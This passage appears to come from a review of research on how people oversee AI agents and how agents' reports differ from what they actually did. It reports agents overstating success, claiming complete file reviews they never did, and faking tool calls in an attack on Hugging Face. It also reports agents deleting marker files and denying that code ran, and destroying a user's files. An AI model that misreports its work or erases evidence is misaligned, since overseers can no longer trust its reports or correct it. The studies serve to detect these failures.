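With only 24 wrong answers per interface, though, the study could easily have missed a real improvement of 20 percentage points. The interval for the gain in speed also includes zero. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero and is probably too narrow, because some of the 11 verdicts for each interface came from the same people. Participants could also browse the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two conditions.

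The green ticks are one likely reason for the misplaced confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the annotations by hand and deliberately followed the trace, even where it was wrong. If the agent had wrongly recorded that it met a requirement, the checklist showed a tick, which made the false claim more conspicuous. *ReUseIt* (2025), which describes a system for reusing web agents' workflows, recommends comparing an agent's claims with changes in the page's DOM, screenshots and browser logs. Ticks based on such comparisons would be more reliable.

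Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, examined 96 runs by web agents and found that only about 3 of the 12 steps in an average run mattered for checking the answer. The rest were scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches. They then built a tool that picks out the pages the agent relied on and reopens them live, with the agent's filters and search terms restored and the evidence highlighted. If the agent looked for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the user can see the wrong location and correct it on the page.

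Fourteen people each did four tasks with this tool and four with a more ordinary display, which showed the agent's answer and links to its sources. Both displays included the step-by-step trace. On tasks they got right, participants took 130 seconds with the tool and 168 without it. Their average confidence was also higher with the tool, at 6.05 out of 7 compared with 4.82. But when the agent's answer was wrong, they submitted the right one in 19 of 28 cases with the tool and 17 of 28 without it. A rough 95% interval for that difference runs from 18 percentage points worse with the tool to 32 points better.

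The small difference may be partly because people without the tool opened the websites themselves and often repeated the agent's searches, so they could find much the same evidence, but more slowly. Zhang and colleagues also observed that some participants checked whether the agent had taken the expected steps without asking whether those steps were correct.

### Checks that could not reveal the fault

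In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues studied reviewers who had all the evidence they needed. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. They could read the requirements and the code, edit it, run it on their own examples, and question the agent. They also had to run a set of automatic checks, and were warned in the instructions that these covered only basic functionality.

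In two of each participant's six tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning one that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%). The number of tasks that reached each stage shows that they rarely missed a defect because of inactivity.

| Stage | Tasks, out of 71 |
| --- | --- |
| The participant did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| The participant checked something specific to the requirements | 40 |
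| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all of these stages.

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up each gym member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose the bug by entering a charge of 40 and a refund of 40, since the code would return 40 instead of 0. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the bug, and testing a cancelled charge would not, because the code handled cancelled charges correctly.

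The biggest loss came between the first two stages. In 23 tasks, people made only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In another five, they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect, and in five more they produced evidence of the defect but misread it. These were failures of attention and reasoning, because anyone could find the defect by reading the code closely enough.

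Participants gave little sign of knowing they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unresolved defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better indicator of whether they had resolved the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

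After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had done. Participants then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They were no more likely to do extra checks than before, but they aimed their checks better and interpreted the results better. Either the feedback or practice alone may have caused the improvement.

A visible failure may also make participants briefly more attentive. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task where the automatic checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the result justifies little more than a larger study.

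The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on the gym charges, so a different choice of defects could have produced an overall rate very different from 39%. That figure therefore isn't a general estimate of the share of bugs that programmers catch. The breakdown by stage is more useful because it shows where reviews went wrong.

### Watching an agent on manipulative pages

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues studied people who supervise an agent while it acts, and so have less time than reviewers of finished work. They built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a consent box ticked in advance or an extra item slipped into the cart. Twenty-two participants did eight of the tasks themselves. For the other eight, they watched a recording of OpenAI's agent Operator that showed the rendered pages next to the agent's plan in text, and they could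 pause it or stop the task.

Tang and colleagues report that supervising the agent made people less likely to fall for the design in 14 of the 16 tasks. Their published rates show that people did better in 10 tasks, the same in four (100% either way) and worse in two. The share who avoided sharing data through a ticked box rose from 33% to 80%, and the share who avoided an unnecessary registration fell from 40% to 25%. Each rate is based on about 11 people, so both declines could easily be due to chance.

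Some of this success was due to the agent. When Tang and colleagues had tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask for confirmation at the other five. Supervisors could therefore score well on the 11 without doing anything. The other five are a better test of what supervisors contribute. On those, between 25% and 82% of supervisors avoided the manipulation, and they did better than people working alone on four of the five.

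Supervisors also avoided many designs by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Stopping early protects the user but leaves the task unfinished.

Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of cases when they supervised an agent, compared with 59% when they worked alone. The difference is small, but their comments support the finding that they paid less attention when supervising. Several had looked only at the product the agent picked, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling.

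Part of the problem may be missing information, because a recording shows only what the agent looked at, and even close study can't reveal a page it never visited. Two participants examined the single tab the agent had opened and missed alternatives in other tabs.

The text beside the video did not fill the gap. Eight people said they switched between the plan and the video and often missed actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, for instance whether it had picked a product because it was the cheapest. The video showed what the agent did but not why, so a short, accurate written explanation at the right moment might have helped more than a sharper image.

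*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites another study comparing ways to oversee computer-use agents. In that study, the oversight method affected how often users were exposed to problematic actions more than how well they corrected them.

### When the supervisor can't see the screen

A sighted supervisor who doubts the log can look at the page, but a blind supervisor usually depends on a screen reader, which reads the same accessibility data that many agents do. If a button has no name in that data, both the supervisor and the agent may be unable to tell what it does.

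Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues tested agents under screen-reader conditions, but *Are We There Yet?* followed eight blind screen-reader users for three weeks as they used an agent on their own computers. They gave it 1,258 commands in 12 Windows applications. The agent's interface gave audio feedback after each action and at the end of each task. The agent ran on GPT-5 and received screenshots as well as the Windows accessibility tree, so it could have information that its user lacked. This made the user more dependent on its reports.

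The agent completed 52.5% of the commands. It partly completed another 34% (431) and made no valid progress or produced a wrong result on the remaining 13%. Four annotators later assigned these labels from the recorded runs. The study did not measure how many of the errors the users noticed, so readers have to infer from the kinds of error what the users could have verified.

Users could have checked for some of these errors fairly easily. When a user asked for the font Arial at size 14, the agent sometimes changed the font but not the size. Screen readers can announce both, so a user who thought to check would notice the mistake. In Excel, the agent once kept creating new sheets because it did not recognise that it had finished. A user could find the extra sheets by moving through the tabs.

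Other errors were harder to detect. When a user asked for custom margins in Word, the agent reported that no matching option existed. The option does exist, but to confirm this the user would have to search the menus and dialogs, which is the work they had delegated. The appearance of a chart or the layout of a slide is even harder to check if the program doesn't describe it in text. In these cases, listening more carefully would not help because the user doesn't have the evidence.

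Participants wanted the agent to explain its plans and to ask before actions that were hard to verify or undo. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Some kept the agent away from banking, passwords and personal documents. Some also stopped giving it certain kinds of task after repeated failures, so the 52.5% applies only to the tasks they were still willing to delegate. This caution is sensible, but people can adjust only to the failures they notice.

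Blind people can compare an AI system's output with other sources. In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), one participant scans the barcode on a tin before asking an AI system to describe it. The barcode identifies the contents independently of the AI's reading of the image, so it provides a separate check on the description. Another participant stops using the system when it gives inconsistent answers about money or a document, and calls a sighted volunteer instead.

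Software can also bring the user in before an error happens. *Morae* (2025) describes an agent for blind and low-vision people that pauses at ambiguous points so that the user can choose. If someone asks for sparkling water and the shop has several kinds, the user can pick one before the agent adds anything to the cart. This only works if the agent recognises that there is a choice to make.

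## Comparisons of agents' reports with what they did

Many users give an agent a task, do something else, and then read only its final report, not its trace. The report is usually the shortest text proxy of a run, and it can read the same whether the task succeeded or failed. Researchers can measure how often reports are wrong by comparing them with something the agent didn't compose, such as its command log or the files it left behind.

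*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* compares agents' reports with their actions in 5,115 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, the claims referred to only 9.4% of the actions. Summaries have to leave things out, so this isn't a fault in itself. But reports covered almost as much in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code (1.6 percentage points less), so a sparse report does little to predict such changes.

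When an agent departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the log of its actions. The measure is coarse because it reduces a handful of claims to six types of action, but it suggests that reports are least informative about departures from the plan, which users might most want to know about.

### Reports on real programming work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, used the same collection to study false and unsupported claims. They began with 1,221 passages that *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an earlier study of 20,574 sessions, had marked as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept a claim only if the user had challenged it and the agent had then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. Two researchers independently compared each claim with the request and the agent's records. They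 could classify 339 claims, some in more than one category.

| Problem | Claims | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent said a plugin should start normally, but had tested it only with a stand-in for the real program |
| Misreported observation | 45 (13.3%) | The agent counted 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 (12.4%) | The agent presented a guess about why audio was silent as the established cause |
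| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 28 (8.3%) | The agent said a fix was part of a change that had been final for over an hour before the fix existed |

In one session, a user's program was failing because its database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them, and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before the program needs them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user challenged the claim, the agent looked at the routine again and found that it discarded every database instruction, because each one began with a comment. The agent had described its edit accurately and was wrong only about the result, so a reviewer who compared the report with the list of edits would have found no discrepancy.

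The 69.3% is a share of the false claims that users noticed and agents admitted. It probably overstates this category's share of all false claims, since a program that still crashes is easier to notice than a wrong count.

To estimate how often reports contain false claims, Yang and colleagues separately sampled 435 reports, each from a different session. Of these, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained more than one. They did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had run no test. Their published accuracy figures for a detector imply that about one in five of the individual claims they could check was unfaithful.

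These rates come from sessions that developers chose to publish, and may not apply to private company code. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* warns that an agent's commands and edits may happen outside the chat log, so a missing entry doesn't prove that the agent did nothing. Still, some reports clearly contradict the log. In one session from *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, the agent reported "All tests pass", but the only commands in the log that touched the tests were text searches through the test files.

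Correcting a false claim took a median of three further user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time in Yang and colleagues' cases. A few long cases raised the means to 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes.

### File reviews with unread files

Researchers studying recorded sessions have to reconstruct what the agent should have done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) instead set tasks in which they could measure this, in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked 12 models to review fixed collections of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service or check a set of mathematical proofs. Each collection was small enough for every model to process at once, and the instructions asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

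A file counted as read if the agent's tools returned even one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one required file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). A judge model compared the agents' reports with the list of unread files. The researchers had also planted defects in the files, which let them measure what the reviews missed.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
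| --- | --- | --- |
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and disclosed it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unread but claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Smyth and colleagues call an incomplete run misleading if the agent explicitly claimed a complete review or failed to mention the gap. Misleading runs make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The comparison between models depends heavily on whether silence about the gap counts as misleading. Opus 5 explicitly claimed a complete review in 59% of its incomplete runs and was never merely silent. Grok 4.6 made such a claim in only 10% of its incomplete runs but failed to mention the gap in another 66%.

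Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects 1.8 times as often as agents that had read something from every file. This was almost certainly because of what they hadn't read, not because of the false claim. Across all runs, agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% of the others. Agents that admitted their gaps missed defects even more often, but telling users about the gaps gave them a reason to look further.

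To test whether delegation helps, Smyth and colleagues also required six of the models to hand parts of the review to subagents, which report back to the main agent. More reviews then covered every file, but among those still incomplete, the share of misleading reports rose for the Claude models and stayed at or near 100% for the GPT models. A main agent's only evidence of what a subagent did may be the subagent's report, so it may sometimes pass on a false claim without the evidence to recognise it.

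The 67.9% is not an estimate of the rate for ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues used only five tasks, which they developed mainly by testing versions on Claude Opus. They made the collections large and spread the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

### Claims about effects

Agents also make false claims about what their actions changed. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build and extend other agents, then tested the results on new cases. In the tasks that involved extending an existing product, 33 runs delivered an agent to test. Each delivered agent handled six cases, and the researchers compared its claims with its effect log (a record of the changes it made), the resulting state and the output files. In 13 of the 33 runs, the agent's claims contradicted this evidence in at least one case.

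One agent reported that it had applied a set of file changes exactly once, but the test environment had recorded no such change on the local machine, and a file that should have been copied there was missing.

A run counted toward the 13 in 33 if there was a contradiction in even one of its six cases, so the figure is not the share of reports that were false. The delivered agents were also poor products, with some requested capability missing, unused or incomplete in 28 of the 33 runs. Some false claims may therefore come from faulty software that reports success at the end of a procedure regardless of what happened during it.

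Other agents understate their progress. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) told customer-service agents to label each message with the task's current stage, and worked out the correct stage from the environment state. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were right 74% to 100% of the time in the middle of a task, but only 48% to 64% of the time once it was complete. (The figures for GPT-6 Astra ignore a formatting error in its replies.) Every wrong label at completion gave an earlier stage, possibly because the agents were waiting for the customer to confirm that the problem was solved. An overseer therefore can't correct for errors by assuming that every report is too optimistic.

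### Why reports are wrong

An agent may falsely report success because it never checked the result, misread it, or ignored clear evidence of failure. Telling agents to check their work would mainly help those that hadn't checked.

Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, provide unusually good data for telling these causes apart. They asked agents running on seven models to copy a file to another site in a storage network and confirm that it had arrived. The service accepts a request before moving any data, so a successful command doesn't show that the file has arrived. In 23 of 56 runs, the file did not arrive within 30 seconds, but the agents reported success in 21 of those. The researchers then examined what each agent had read before reporting.

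| Evidence before the false report | Reports |
| --- | --- |
| The agent had not checked | 1 |
| It took the service's acceptance of the job as proof of arrival | 5 |
| It read the total size of the folder instead of the file's size | 4 |
| It read that nothing was at the destination | 6 |
| The file did arrive, but after the deadline | 5 |

Only one of the 21 false reports came from an agent that hadn't looked. Nine came from agents that misread a signal or looked at the wrong one, and six from agents that had seen that the file wasn't there. The other five were false only because of the 30-second deadline, which the original instructions apparently didn't mention. (The study's timing data suggest four such cases, not five.)

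Even this breakdown can't show how the model handled the evidence. The six agents that found nothing at the destination may have expected the file to arrive shortly, or they may have failed to take in what they read, and the log looks the same in both cases.

A smaller set of cases comes from the reports that the coding agents in *AgentSWE* wrote about their own building work. Wang and colleagues found that the records contradicted 9 of 61 reports. All nine were among the 40 that claimed completion; the other 21 reports admitted partial completion or failure. Six of the nine concerned agents built from scratch. In four of these, the builder vouched for code it had never run in its final form. In the other two, the builder contradicted feedback it had already received. One of these two builders said that its research agent was validated and that all its citations worked, shortly after an evaluator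 scored both test cases 5 out of 100 and found no matching citations.

In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in simulated houses that saw only camera images and received no confirmation that their actions had worked. When the researchers added feedback on actions, the agents generally completed more tasks, but reports improved only for models whose reports had already tended to match what they had achieved.

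None of these studies shows that an agent meant to deceive. Training that rewards apparent success could encourage false reports, just as it can encourage an agent to hide errors from a log. Smyth and colleagues considered this a possible explanation but did not test it.

### Three incidents

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's coding agent Gemini CLI to move the files from his programming experiments into a new folder. The agent issued a command to create the folder and continued as if the command had worked. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the folder did not exist, and the agent's move commands overwrote all but one of the files. This can happen because some systems treat the name of a missing folder as a new name for the file, so each file moved replaces the one before it.

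Gupta noticed when he couldn't find the folder on his desktop. After several failed searches, the agent told him, "I cannot find your files. I have lost your data." Slashdot quotes this from Gupta's post about the incident.

The public account depends on that post and on a session record that Gupta published, which the AI Incident Database describes as "purported". The cause is also uncertain. After the loss, the agent guessed that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently". A news article archived by the database instead says that the agent did not recognise that the command had failed. Neither explanation establishes whether the agent overlooked an error message or had no sign of the failure until it checked.

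The other two incidents come from the sessions that Yang and colleagues reconstructed, in which the agents admitted their errors. In one, a user wanted an agent to update a pull request, a proposed change to a shared project. The agent merged the code, ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But the pull request was connected to a contributor's separate copy of the project, and the agent had uploaded its work to the main copy.

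The tests did pass, but they couldn't show where the agent had uploaded the code, and the user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent first tried uploading to a different branch name, which changed nothing. It only later found that it was using the wrong copy of the project. It then uploaded the work to the right place and checked that the pull request had changed.

In the third incident, an agent uploaded a fix for a live service and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". It relied on a health check that had passed for an older version of the code. After the user challenged the report, further checks showed that the old program was still running and the new version had not started.

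Incidents like these show that a harm can happen, but not how often. We know about them because someone noticed and kept a record, and nobody knows how many similar runs went well or failed unnoticed. The best-known cases are likely to involve obvious losses, such as missing files, because people notice and publicise those. A random sample like Yang and colleagues' 435 reports is a much better guide to frequency, although it can only reveal errors that left evidence in the record.

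### Checking reports against records and results

One remedy is to have a second model check each claim against the agent's trajectory. Yang and colleagues built such a checker, FaithDetector, using GPT-6 Astra and instructions based on their categories of false claims. It found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 90.9% of its warnings were right. When simply asked to look for unfaithful claims, the same model found 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of its warnings were right. In one case, FaithDetector flagged an agent's report of "infinite scroll" on a page that had a "Load more" button.

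The results depend heavily on the checker's design. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, a smaller model judged that the log supported 67% of a sample of 99 difficult claims, while a person who read the same logs found support for only 36%. FaithDetector's results may somewhat overstate its performance, because the team that designed it also decided which claims were unfaithful. Like any judge that reads only the trajectory, FaithDetector can't find failures that the trajectory doesn't record.

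An agent can also check its own reports. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe on the internal activations of three small open models to predict when an agent was likely to claim success for a task it hadn't completed. When the estimated risk was high, the system told the agent to review its history and correct any unsupported claims. This reduced false completion reports by 40.6% on average. In many of the test tasks, the agent couldn't open a file or complete a download, so its history contained evidence of the failure. It would have less evidence to review if it had never seen the result.

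A check against a log also depends on what the log records and who controls it. In *AgentSWE*, an effect log could mark an operation as complete even though the files had not changed as intended. Smyth and colleagues cite a more serious problem from an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts from a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of them. Logs are more reliable evidence if the agent can't write to them.

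Inspecting only the final files can also miss what an agent did. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes tests in which a planted file could run in place of a normal code library. When it ran, it left a marker file. Agents triggered the planted code in 62 trials but mentioned a security issue in only 13 of their final reports, and some of those falsely denied that the code had run. In some trials, the agent deleted or overwrote the marker, so the final files no longer showed that the code had run. In another, the agent wrote its own report to the marker's location without triggering the code. The researchers could tell these cases apart because they had an independent history of file system changes.

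Orzechowski and colleagues compared several ways to decide whether a file had arrived, using the same 56 copying runs:

| Basis for accepting the task as complete | Failures accepted, out of 23 | Successes rejected, out of 33 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's report | 21 | 9 |
| No errors or service alarms | 14 | 1 |
| A judge that read the trajectory and final answer | 0 | 20 |
| One look at the destination when the agent reported | 1 | 0 |

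The judge accepted no failures, but it also rejected most of the successes, some because its answers were unreadable. A single check of the destination worked almost perfectly on this task. On a second task, which was to delete a file from every site, the same kind of check wrongly accepted 9 of 16 failures.

They then built a separate program that checked the destination every three seconds and accepted the task only if the file arrived before the deadline. If it didn't, the system waited longer or sent the agent back to try again. In 112 new copying runs, half of them with an artificial delay, the program eventually accepted 109 and marked three as unverified. Later checks contradicted none of the 109. This process added 5% to 17% to the cost of running the two models with cost data.

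Clearer instructions alone were less effective. When the researchers told agents exactly what counted as success and to keep checking until the deadline, failures fell from 23 to 8 in 56 runs, but the agents still reported six of those eight as complete.

For copied files, the separate program and the later checks measured only the number of bytes at the destination, so a file of the right size with the wrong contents would have passed both.
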